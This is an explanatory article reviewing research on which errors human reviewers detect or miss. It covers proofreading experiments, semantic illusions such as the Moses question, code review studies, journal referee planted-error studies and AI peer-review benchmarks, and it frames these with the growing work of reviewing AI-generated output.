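# Why human reviewers of AI outputs catch small errors but miss large ones

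## What counts as a small or a large error, and how is detection measured?

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems at work usually review the code, analysis or drafts the systems produce before anyone acts on them, correcting what looks wrong and approving the rest. A common claim is that these reviewers catch small errors but miss large ones, for example by fixing a typo but approving a figure ten times too high or a careful answer to the wrong question. Researchers have tested parts of this claim on proofreaders, programmers, journal referees and, more recently, people checking AI outputs. Their results do not all agree, partly because "large" has several meanings and partly because studies measure detection differently.

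Reviewing AI output is a growing part of some jobs. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported that the company did not define a "contribution" and that its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated that even non-technical staff would need half their work week just to read everything their Claude agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that waiting for a person made up 80% of the elapsed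 time in Claude sessions at the company. Anthropic is an extreme case, but any reviewer with more output than time can give some of it only a light check, so it matters which errors a light check misses.

### Four senses of "large"

An error can be large in several ways. The value may be far from the right one, or the error may do serious damage. The error may also be spread across the output, so that a reviewer can see it only by looking at several parts together. Or the output may rest on a wrong premise or answer the wrong question, even if the work that follows is neat.

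Suppose a manager asks an AI model for the yearly cost of a health service for 2,000 patients. The request states that each patient makes three visits a year and that a visit costs £40. The right answer is 2,000 × 3 × £40 = £240,000. The model produces a one-page note, which might contain any of these faults:

| Fault in the note | Distance from £240,000 | Likely consequence | What a reviewer must look at to see it | Premise and question |
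|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelling | None | None | One word | Both right |
| A printed total of £244,000, after the correct factors | 1.7% too high | Usually slight | One line | Both right |
| A visit cost of £400, giving a consistent £2,400,000 | Ten times too high | The manager drops the service or asks for far too much money | The note and the request | Wrong premise |
| Correct arithmetic for the set-up cost instead of the yearly cost | Depends on the set-up cost | The manager budgets for the wrong thing | The note and the request | Wrong question |

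The misspelling is small in every sense, but the other faults can be small in one sense and large in another. A total of £244,000 is only slightly wrong, but if the manager has exactly £242,000 to spend, that error could stop the service. The size of the error in the set-up answer depends on what equipping the clinic costs. If that happens to be £250,000, the figure is within about 4% of the right one but still useless for planning next year's budget.

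Much of the evidence depends on an error's extent, so extent needs a more exact definition. A *local error* can be identified from a single word, line or cell, though it may still be easy to overlook. A *whole-output error* can be identified only by comparing distant parts of the output, or the output with the original request. The £244,000 total is a local error, although a reader has to multiply along the line to find it. The £400 visit cost is a whole-output error because every line of the note agrees with every other and the £40 appears only in the request.

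Now suppose the model had used the right visit cost but added an extra zero to the total, writing 2,000 × 3 × £40 = £2,400,000. The total and the damage are the same as before, but this time anyone who redoes the sum will find the error. A *gross error* is one that makes the main answer badly wrong, whether in size, premise or question answered. Both errors are gross, but the extra zero is local, while the £400 visit cost runs through the whole note. Evidence that reviewers are good at catching one of these would not show that they catch the other.

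Published corrections to medical research contain the same mixtures. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* graded 38 errors from the errata of clinical trial articles and rated six as major, 20 as minor and 12 as trivial. It counted an error as major if it affected the analysis or interpretation of a primary outcome (the main result a trial measures) and therefore the study's conclusions. One major error was a single wrong number, a study length given as 158 weeks instead of 216, which is about 27% too low. Another was a table that listed severe adverse events instead of serious ones. In drug trials, "severe" describes how intense a reaction is and "serious" describes its outcome, such as a hospital stay or a death, so every cell in the table may have been accurate even though it reported the wrong kind of event.

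Even a tenfold error can be minor if no conclusion depends on it. The minor errors included standard errors mislabelled as standard deviations for a secondary outcome. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so in a group of 100, a reader who trusted the label would think the spread of the data was a tenth of its real size.

### Planted errors, detection rates and false alarms

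Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary document contains, so counting the errors a reviewer found doesn't show how many the reviewer missed. Researchers therefore use a *planted-error study*, in which they insert known errors into a document and measure the *detection rate*, the share of those errors that a reviewer finds. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did this with 607 peer reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review.

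A *share of findings* is the proportion of a reviewer's comments that concern one type of error. It does not show how many errors of that type the reviewer missed. People who argue that reviewers miss large errors often rely on this measure when they point out that most review comments concern trivial matters.

Suppose two reviewers, Ann and Ben, check a long report with 40 minor errors and four major ones. Ann comments on 20 of the minor errors and all four major ones. Because five sixths of her comments concern minor errors, a colleague who saw only the comments might wrongly conclude that she had missed the substance. Ben comments on three minor errors and one major one. He missed three of the four major errors, even though major errors make up a quarter of his comments and only a sixth of Ann's.

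A reviewer's list of findings can mislead because it reflects the mix of errors in the document as well as the reviewer's detection rates. If a document holds *M* major and *m* minor errors, and a reviewer detects them at rates *D* and *d*, then major errors make up *DM* / (*DM* + *dm*) of the findings. When the two rates are equal, this share becomes *M* / (*M* + *m*), which depends only on the document. A reviewer in the *BMJ* study who caught a third of each kind would have reported 64% major errors, because the researchers planted nine major errors and five minor ones. In a document where slips of spelling and style far outnumber false premises, a reviewer who detected both at the same rate would report mostly slips. Calculating *D* from the list of findings therefore requires knowing *M*.

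A list of flagged errors can also be accurate but incomplete. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published AI papers. People examined the 316 potential mistakes it flagged in 60 of these papers, confirmed 263 (83.2%), and judged 86 of those, roughly a third, to be more substantive. Neither percentage measures how many mistakes the checker missed, so the researchers planted 90 mistakes, and the checker found 60.0% of them.

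A detection rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who marked every line as wrong would score 100%. Studies therefore also need to count *false alarms*, correct passages that a reviewer marks as wrong. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this with twelve AI systems as the reviewers, but the design would work for people. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, with at most four per copy so that the copies would stay close to real papers. They also gave every system a clean copy of each paper it reviewed, with no planted errors. Real papers have mistakes of their own, so a complaint about a clean copy could be correct, and the researchers used a mixture of AI judges and mechanical checks to decide which complaints were false alarms. For most of the systems, the false-alarm rate was below 10%.

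Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers but did not measure false alarms, which makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model made 704 comments and caught 66 of the errors. With a high reasoning setting, it made 512 comments and caught 71. Litvak warns that a gap of a few errors is not meaningful, but the 192 extra comments clearly did not help the model catch more of the planted errors. Some of those comments may have described real flaws in the original papers and others may have been wrong, but someone would have to read them all to find out. Across the eleven systems, though, those that made more comments tended to catch more errors.

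Detection rates also depend on which errors the researchers choose to plant. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models quickly found all the errors in it, and their scores spread out between 30 and 71 only after several rounds of making the errors harder. A statement that reviewers catch 60% of errors therefore means little without a description of the errors.

The same caution applies to labels of severity. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their errors as subtle, clear or blatant. Among the numerical errors, a second decimal that differs between a paper's abstract and body counted as subtle, and percentages that add up to more than 100 counted as blatant. Among the general errors, a typo was subtle and a contradiction between abstract and body was blatant. The scale mixes how wrong something is with how easy it is to see. Averaged over the four error types, almost every system detected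 more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, but a scale that runs from subtle to blatant partly guarantees that result. The researchers also point out that the levels are not comparable between types, since a subtle citation error may be much harder to find than a subtle numerical one. Both they and Litvak add that planted errors may differ from naturally occurring ones.

### Two kinds of check

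A reviewer can check the £2,400,000 note part by part. The spelling is correct, 2,000 times three is 6,000, and 6,000 times £400 is £2,400,000. This check catches the misspelling, the £244,000 total and the slipped zero, because each visibly breaks the ordinary rules of spelling or arithmetic. It doesn't catch the set-up answer, and it catches the £400 visit cost only if £400 strikes the reviewer as odd. A diligent reviewer may redo the multiplication and become more confident in a figure that is ten times too high.

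The other check is to compare the answer with an *independent expectation*, the reviewer's own idea of what the answer should be, formed without seeing the output. This expectation can be rough. If six thousand visits cost less than £50 each, the total must be less than £300,000, so an answer of £2,400,000 is clearly wrong. The expectation can also be about the kind of answer. A reviewer who expects an annual cost that rises with the number of patients will question a list of building work and equipment, whatever its total.

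Omissions show most clearly why the part-by-part check is not enough. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every AI reviewer, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, for instance, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the study plan, filed in advance) and the statement that the paper covered all measures and exclusions. Nothing was wrong with the remaining sentences, so only a reader who expected the missing information could notice the gap. This evidence comes from AI reviewers, but a human who only checks whether each sentence looks right has the same problem.

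A rough expectation won't catch the error in the £244,000 total, which is close enough to any sensible estimate to pass. A mistaken expectation produces false alarms. A reviewer who believes that a visit costs £100 will expect £600,000 and send back a correct note. An expectation can also easily lose its independence from the output. Someone who has already read £2,400,000 may come to think that a figure in the millions sounds about right. This is *anchoring*, the influence of a value or answer already seen on a later judgement. Reviewers can guard against it with *blind re-derivation*, which means working out the answer, at least roughly, from the original request before looking at the output. This takes one line of arithmetic for the manager's question, but for a long program or a legal analysis it could take as much work as the task itself.

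## Which errors do readers and proofreaders miss?

Proofreaders working on ordinary prose miss more errors of meaning than errors of spelling. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, measured the difference by planting errors in passages given to 24 adults aged 18 to 24 and 24 aged 64 to 79. Each person read four passages of about 350 words: two easy narratives and two harder descriptions from psychology texts. Every passage contained eight spelling, eight grammar and eight meaning errors, and readers had seven minutes to correct each one on paper. They had to find and correct the errors in two of the passages, but only correct them in the other two, where bold italic type marked each error.

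| Type of error | Example from the passages | Found and corrected without marking | Gain from marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "speech suonds" | 76% | 16 percentage points |
| Grammar | "it plaster itself on the mountain" | 63% | 19 percentage points |
| Meaning | "these many elements to cover these few needs" | 39% | 37 percentage points |

In an unmarked passage, the average reader corrected about six of the eight misspellings but only about three of the eight meaning errors. These figures don't account for false alarms.

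The examples suggest why. "Suonds" is wrong in any sentence, so a reader needs to look at only one word. Shafto created the meaning error by swapping "few" and "many", which left the spelling and grammar correct. To catch it, a reader has to hold the whole clause in mind and realise that people stretch a few elements to cover many needs, not the reverse. Shafto argues that skilled readers recognise words automatically, while combining the meanings of several words takes attention. In earlier experiments that Shafto cites, background noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on context but did not affect their search for misspellings. This fits the explanation, as does the finding that older readers did as well as younger ones on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning. Shafto did not measure attention directly, so its role is an inference.

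### Knowing the correction is not enough

Shafto's results for passages with marked errors are evidence against another explanation, that people miss meaning errors because they don't know what the text should say. Readers missed 39% of the unmarked errors but gave a wrong correction for only 7% of the marked ones, and marking helped most with meaning errors. However, readers still failed to correct about a quarter of the marked meaning errors.

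Hacker and colleagues (1994), in *Text Revision*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. Their participants first looked for errors in a text and later tried to correct the same errors in workbook exercises. For grammar and meaning, people who found an error generally knew how to correct it, but many who knew how to correct it had not found it. For spelling, knowing the right form may have been enough to find the error. Plumb and colleagues (1994), in *Error-Correction in Text*, similarly found that high school and college students mainly had difficulty finding the errors.

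In a second experiment, Hacker and colleagues gave one group of readers comprehension questions about the text, another group questions about its surface features, and a third group no questions. Both groups with questions found nearly twice as many meaning errors as the third group, but no more spelling or grammar errors. Because the surface questions worked too, the benefit may have come from reading the text more closely. Either way, the readers already knew enough to find many of the errors they would otherwise have missed.

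A small error can be hard to see if it closely resembles the correct form. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023) asked Danish high school students to underline errors while reading for comprehension, and analysed the results of 211 of them. The students noticed grammar errors more often than spelling errors, most of which did not change how the word sounded. Søby and colleagues also describe a French study in which readers noticed scrambled words such as "toujousr" (for "toujours") most often, then grammar errors, and then misspellings that sound right.

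Meaning errors are not always the hardest. In *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws*, Cameron and colleagues (1997) gave children in the second to fifth grades passages to revise for a class newspaper. The meaning errors were not especially difficult for the children, and the fourth- and fifth-graders corrected about three quarters of all the planted errors. The meaning errors may have been more obvious than Shafto's.

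Familiarity with a text helped people find errors in some experiments but not in all of them. Levy and Begin (1984), in *Proofreading familiar text*, found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew, confirming an earlier result of Levy's on spelling errors. They favoured the explanation that readers who already understand a text can spend more attention on checking it, over the idea that readers had merely become better at scanning the words. But *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes a study in which people became less likely to detect errors as the text became more familiar. That study showed participants whole essays at first but only separate sentences at the test, which may explain the difference. In other experiments, people who had typed out a passage became better at noticing its misspellings,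 while people who had used its information to write their own essay did not. Much of this work concerns misspellings, so it is weak evidence on whether a second reading would expose a false premise.

### Moses and the survivors

Readers can miss a wrong word in a short sentence even when they know the right one. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two", although many of them know the biblical story is about Noah. Psychologists call this a *semantic illusion*, in which the reader understands the sentence as if it contained the correct word.

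In this illusion, the animals and the ark bring a familiar story to mind. Moses seems to belong there because he too is an Old Testament leader who received messages from God. Readers recall the requested number from the story and answer without checking the name, though they say Noah when asked afterwards who built the ark.

Erickson and Mattson demonstrated the effect in 1981 with four questions of this kind. They warned participants that some questions might be faulty and counted an error as missed only if the person turned out to know the correct fact. Participants still gave the ordinary answer 52.3% of the time, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) reports a figure of 81% for the Moses question. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. Bohan also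 describes later work in which nearly 90% of people agreed that a man can marry his widow's sister, even though a man who has a widow is dead.

Laziness explains little of this. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students multiple-choice questions that always included "can't say" as an option, and the students still gave the ordinary answer to almost half of the faulty ones. In later experiments, people could win or lose money depending on their answers, but this reduced the illusion only slightly.

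Barton and Sanford (1993) showed how much the surrounding story affects whether readers notice an error. In their best-known passage, which Bohan reproduces, a tourist flight crashes on the border between France and Spain, leaving wreckage in both countries. The authorities are deciding where to bury the survivors, and the reader has to suggest a place. Many readers name a country without noticing that survivors are alive.

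In one experiment, Barton and Sanford compared this air crash with a collision between two cyclists. Only 33% of readers noticed the problem in the air crash version, compared with 80% in the bicycle version. Both versions used the same absurd word, but people expect to read about survivors after an air disaster and not after a bicycle accident. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, lists results for four wordings of the question. Detection ranged from 26% to 46% for the air crash and from 73% to 93% for the bicycle crash, so the difference did not depend on one wording.

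More contradictory wording did not help readers notice the error. In Büttner's table, 60% of readers objected to burying "survivors" in the original type of story, but only 23% objected to burying the "surviving dead" (Bohan puts the first figure at 66%). The phrase contradicts itself, but "dead" is the word a reader expects in a question about burial. Extra detail could also make the error harder to notice. In another version, 76% of readers noticed it when the added information was irrelevant, and 49% when the information concerned the place of burial.

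These results suggest that a wrong word is easier to miss when it suits the topic and when the surrounding text does too. The same could be true of a wrong answer. In the clinic example, a note that gives the set-up cost instead of the yearly cost would still be about patients, equipment and money, so nothing in it would look out of place.

### "Good enough" reading and its rivals

According to the "good enough" account of reading, people often stop interpreting a sentence once they have a meaning that seems adequate for their purpose. The traditional view is that they combine the meaning of every word into a complete interpretation. Bohan calls stopping early *shallow processing* and reviews several kinds of evidence for it. For instance, people asked to paraphrase "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" often answered that all head injuries deserve attention. The sentence literally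 means that every head injury should be ignored, but the readers had substituted what a sensible person would mean.

Researchers disagree about how the shortcut works. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, argue that readers compare the words in a question with what they remember and accept a word if enough of its features match. On this account, Moses can pass for Noah because the two share many features, while Nixon shares almost none. Barton and Sanford instead propose that readers first check how well a word fits the situation, and examine it closely only if it fits badly. Matching word features alone can't easily explain their bicycle experiment, because "survivors" meant the same thing in both stories. Both accounts could be right, since a reader could use both kinds of match.

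The sound of a word may also affect whether people notice an error. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked people about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted the question, even though they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. Büttner objects that this may have little to do with sound, because the surname Armstrong fits the moon landing.

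Another explanation is that readers notice the wrong word but politely answer what the questioner meant. Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested this by telling some participants to ignore any errors and answer the gist of each question, and others to report the errors. If people noticed the errors anyway, reporting them should have been the easier task. As Kamas and colleagues recount, participants were faster and more accurate when answering the gist. Readers also weren't skipping the wrong word, since Erickson and Mattson's participants had read the questions aloud, and Reder and Kusbit's spent, if anything, longer on wrong words they missed than on ones they caught.

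Readers may not detect the errors they miss even unconsciously. Bohan and Sanford (2008), in *Semantic Anomalies at the Borderline of Consciousness*, tracked people's eyes as they read and found disruption only when readers also reported the error. *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, which measured electrical activity in the brain, likewise found no sign that readers unconsciously detected the errors they missed. Bohan's thesis found some hints of unconscious processing, but they were weak and need replication. If the first two findings hold, a reviewer who misses a plausible error may not have even a vague feeling that something is wrong.

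People still miss errors when the right fact is fresh in memory. Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts beforehand, for example that Noah took two of each animal. This made them quicker and better at answering the questions but no better at noticing the wrong names. Kamas and colleagues instead began with a question that brought out the difference between the right and wrong names, such as which sea Moses parted. According to Büttner's table, people then missed 30% of the errors, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question. Thinking about how the wrong answer differs from the right one seems to help.

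Drawing attention to the suspect word also appears to help, but this may be partly because it makes readers object more often, even to sound text. Bohan reports that readers rejected the false statement about Moses 90.8% of the time when it began "It was Moses who", and 65.9% of the time when it emphasised the animals. Kamas and colleagues suspected that emphasis made people readier to object to anything. In one of their experiments, participants first studied the true facts with either the key name or the answer in capital letters. Those who had seen "NOAH" later detected 75% of the faulty questions, compared with 63% for those who had seen "TWO", but their accuracy on the sound questions was lower, at 90% compared with 94%. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones. Büttner notes that when Kamas and colleagues put the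 wrong word itself in capitals in a later experiment, participants became better at telling the questions apart and also readier to object.

### Longer texts and other readers

Most of the errors in these experiments are local, meaning that a single line is enough to reveal them, such as a proposal to bury living people. Fewer studies have tested whole-output errors, such as contradictions between separate passages. Bohan cites work by Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), who found that people noticed contradictions more often in one-paragraph texts than in three-paragraph texts. Shafto cites a study by Zabrucky and colleagues in which older adults were as good as younger ones at finding surface errors and violations of general knowledge, but worse at finding inconsistencies within a text, especially between sentences that were not next to each other. Both results suggest that contradictions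 are harder to find when the conflicting statements are further apart. Even three paragraphs is short compared with most reports or programs that people review at work.

Practice in reviewing does not necessarily help people find problems that run through a whole text. Weiler (2024), in *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts*, tested undergraduate students of English at the start and end of a one-semester writing course that trained them in peer review. By the end, they were more accurate overall because they were better at identifying local problems and raised far fewer false alarms. They were no better at identifying global problems, which included weaknesses in content, organisation and cohesion. This is only indirect evidence about gross errors, since a disorganised essay is different from one built on a false premise.

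The readers in these studies were mostly students and volunteers, often reading about subjects they had no special knowledge of. Specialists may do better. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether people still miss such errors in their own field, and Speckmann and Unkelbach summarise the result as a weaker illusion among experts. Experts who are rushed could lose some of that advantage, because in a Dutch experiment that Bohan describes, people missed 18.3% of the faulty questions when told to be accurate and given no time limit, but 32.9% when told to be both accurate and fast.

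Meaning errors also vary in how much they matter. One of Shafto's passages had the words "smokers" and "nonsmokers" swapped, which would reverse the conclusion of a medical report. Another error described the snow on a mountain as "never building up", which hardly affects a story about climbing. Shafto did not grade the errors by their consequences, so the 39% figure averages serious and harmless ones together. Readers may have been better or worse at finding the most serious errors.

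## Do expert reviewers of code and papers miss serious flaws more than minor ones?

Code reviewers and journal referees know their subjects much better than most participants in the reading experiments did, and researchers who study them often grade errors by seriousness. In the study that best allows a comparison, referees found a larger share of a paper's major errors than of its minor ones, although they missed most of both. Seriousness alone therefore doesn't seem to make experts miss an error. It matters more what the reviewer is looking for and how attractive the result is.

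### What code reviewers comment on

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change to a program, usually before it becomes part of the product. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the 388 defects found in nine industrial reviews and the 371 found in 23 student reviews. A defect was anything the review team agreed was a departure from good quality. About 75% of the defects did not affect what the software visibly does. Mäntylä and Lassenius call these *evolvability defects* because they make a program harder to understand or change later, as a misleading name or a block of duplicated code does. *Functional defects* affect how the program behaves when it runs.

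Earlier counts were similar. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe Siy and Votta's study of 130 code inspections, in which 60% of the findings were evolvability defects, 18% were functional defects and 22% were false alarms. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the findings were evolvability defects. O'Neill reported that 85% of the defects in more than 3,000 inspections did not affect execution, but Mäntylä and Lassenius warn that O'Neill describes the methods only vaguely.

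Programmers may ignore or misunderstand a reviewer's comment, so *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified more than 1,400 changes that programmers actually made to code under review. The changes came from two projects, one that monitors software quality and one that simulates the movement of molecules. About 75% of the changes again concerned maintainability and 25% concerned function. Changes to explanatory comments in the code made up 20% of the total, and changes to names made up 10%. Programmers discarded 7% to 35% of the review comments, and 10% to 22% of the changes did not follow from any written comment.

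These percentages are shares of the defects reviewers found, so they don't prove that reviewers focus on names and miss bugs. The code may have contained about three evolvability defects for every functional one.

Code that reaches a reviewer probably contains few functional defects, because programmers often run and test it first. Testing removes some functional defects but cannot detect evolvability defects, as Mäntylä and Lassenius point out. A careful reviewer of well-tested code could therefore produce the same 75:25 split as a careless reviewer of untested code. Mäntylä and Lassenius also cite an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, but this figure covers all defects together, so it doesn't show which kinds reviewers miss.

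The two categories also don't correspond to serious and minor errors. A functional defect might be minor, such as a rounding error on a screen that few people open. Evolvability defects can slow later work. Bandi and colleagues compared two versions of a system that did the same things but differed in structure. According to Mäntylä and Lassenius, programmers took 28% longer to add functions to the badly structured version and 36% longer to fix errors in it. Some evolvability defects are also hard to fix. Beller and colleagues note that changing a program's structure, unlike correcting a name, requires a deep understanding of the system.

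Counting changes can also hide differences between reviewers, because two reviewers could prompt the same number of changes even if only one found the bug that mattered. Beller and colleagues found that the number of changes did not depend on who did the review, but they also cite work by Hatton, who found stark differences in how well individual reviewers find defects.

### Bugs that reviewers were not looking for

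Experiments with known bugs can show what reviewers miss. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review code containing security vulnerabilities. These were either an error message that reveals sensitive information or an encryption method that attackers may be able to break. Of the participants, 71% had at least three years' experience as professional developers and 65% reviewed code every day.

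Braz and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group simply reviewed the code. Another was told that the review was about security and given a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same security instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist covered security in general, and the other's was short and tailored to the code and its vulnerabilities.

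Braz and colleagues report that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. This is a large effect whether the figure refers to probability or to odds (the number of people who succeed for each one who fails), which researchers often use to report such results. An eightfold rise in probability is possible only if no more than one in eight reviewers found the vulnerability without being asked to focus on security. An eightfold rise in odds could mean, for example, an increase from 30% to about 77%.

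The checklists did not significantly improve on the instruction. This is surprising for the tailored checklist, which Braz and colleagues wrote with the vulnerabilities in mind. Perhaps the reviewers who could recognise the problem needed only the instruction, and the others could not recognise it even with a hint.

These vulnerabilities are serious, but a single line of code may be enough to reveal one, such as the use of a weak encryption method. Braz and colleagues give the example of a breach at Yahoo that affected three billion accounts, many of whose passwords were protected by a method that attackers can break quickly. If reviewers missed errors only because they had to connect distant parts of a program, they should have easily found a one-line weakness without any instruction.

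Braz and colleagues attribute the result to what they call developers' mental attitude. Many developers do not think of security as their responsibility, or they rely on colleagues and tools to deal with it. In an earlier experiment by Braz and others, developers missed a well-known vulnerability during an ordinary review, but a significant number found it once they were told the code contained one. The same thing happens when people write code. Naiakshina and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to program a way of storing passwords, but asked only half of them for a secure solution. Twelve students in that half included some protection, and none of the others did. These programmers resemble the readers in Hacker and colleagues' study, who often knew how to correct an error they had not found.

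If reviewers find more of what they are told to look for, they might find less of everything else. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with 85 developers. Most code review tools show reviewers the comments that others have already made. Spadini and colleagues expected a comment about one bug to help reviewers find similar bugs but distract them from different ones. They showed some participants an existing comment and hid it from others, then checked whether each person found another bug of the same type and a bug of a different type.

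The comment helped only when it pointed out a missing check for a null value. A null value means that data is absent, and a program can crash if it tries to use one. Reviewers do not usually look for this problem in a function's inputs, and those who saw the comment were much more likely to find another example of it. Spadini and colleagues found no evidence that the comment made any difference for the other three bugs in the experiment. It did not seem to distract anyone from the bugs it did not mention.

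This is reassuring, but 85 people divided between two pieces of code and two conditions are too few to rule out a modest distracting effect. About 70% of the participants showed the expected bias in a separate psychological test, so they were not unusually resistant to suggestion. Together with the results of Braz and colleagues, the experiment suggests that a prompt is most useful for problems reviewers would not otherwise think about, and adds little when they are already looking for the problem.

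### Bugs in the last file

A bug's position in the list of files can also affect whether reviewers find it. Most code review tools list changed files alphabetically, regardless of how risky each change is. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar et al., 2023) analyzed reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial program for software developers, using the 9,475 of 51,566 reviews that were suitable. On average, a review covered about 15 files, and fewer than two received a comment.

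Files further down the list received a smaller share of the comments, though the correlation was weak (−0.121). Bagirov and colleagues also scored each review as one divided by the position of the first file with a comment. The average score was 0.537 for the alphabetical list, compared with 0.491 if the files had been in random order. These results are again based on comments rather than known errors, so reviewers may have paid less attention to the later files, or those files may have had fewer problems.

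In *First come first served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues planted two unrelated bugs in two files and gave the code to 106 participants, swapping the positions of the two files for half of them. Position made no difference for one bug. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last rather than first. If half of the reviewers would find such a bug in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last. The bug was equally serious in both positions, so fatigue or lack of time is a more likely explanation for the difference than anything about the bug itself.

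Reviewers who have too little attention for everything do not always miss the serious problems. Spadini and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some developers read a program's tests before reading the program itself. These developers found more defects in the tests than the other reviewers did, and just as many in the program. They did miss some of the program's maintainability problems, which are less serious than bugs.

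### Major and minor errors in the same paper

The experiments on code did not compare serious and minor bugs directly. Studies of journal referees come closer, because some researchers have planted both kinds of error in one manuscript. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They received 203 reviews, 199 of which recommended what the journal should do with the paper.

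| Recommendation | Number of reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |

Contrary to the common claim, all three groups found a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones. Across the 199 reviewers, the detection rates work out to about 34% for major errors and 23% for minor ones. The average reviewer still missed between six and seven of the ten major errors.

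Referees' reports may understate how many minor errors the reviewers saw, because someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to mention a mislabelled column as well. The figures partly fit this explanation. The gap between major and minor errors was about 14 percentage points among reviewers who recommended rejection, but only about eight points among those who recommended revision, who had more reason to list small corrections. Still, reviewers who recommended revision also reported a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones.

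Alternatively, the major errors may have been more obvious, so Baxt and colleagues' study does not establish that serious errors are generally easier to find. But it shows that experts can find major errors more often than minor ones in the same document, so the rule that reviewers catch small errors and miss large ones does not hold for all expert review.

In the *BMJ* study described earlier, Schroter and colleagues found similarly low detection rates for major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

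In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. A clinical trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are comparable at the start. If the assignment is biased, a difference between the groups at the end may have nothing to do with the treatment, and the main result cannot be trusted. This makes biased randomisation one of the most damaging errors a trial can have. Medical reviewers also learn to look for it, and the methods section is the obvious place to check.

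Even so, many reviewers missed the biased randomisation. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. The reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall. These differences don't show that a critical attitude improves detection, because reviewers who find a fatal flaw are naturally more likely to recommend rejection.

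Reviewers also differed widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on* reports an average of 2.58 errors for the first paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently of the other errors, the standard deviation could not have been much more than 1.4. Some reviewers must have been considerably better or more thorough than others, or at least more willing to write down everything they saw. When an editor uses only one or two reviewers, the number of errors they catch therefore depends partly on luck.

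### Could training close the gap?

The papers in the *BMJ* study came from a trial of reviewer training that Schroter, Black and colleagues had reported four years earlier in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a control group received neither. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to assess a clinical trial critically.

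On the second paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group found 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Trained reviewers therefore found about one more of the nine major errors. By the third paper, about six months later, the averages were 3.37 and 3.18, compared with 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Including minor errors in the scores did not change the results.

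Training had a clearer effect on the reviewers' recommendations. The second paper had so many major errors that rejection was the right decision, and 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended it, compared with 76% of the control group. The trained reviewers did not spend significantly longer on the paper, and they still missed about two thirds of its major errors.

These figures may overstate how many errors reviewers in general find. Only 48% of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues approached agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 among those who continued. But the participants were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, so some may have made less effort than usual.

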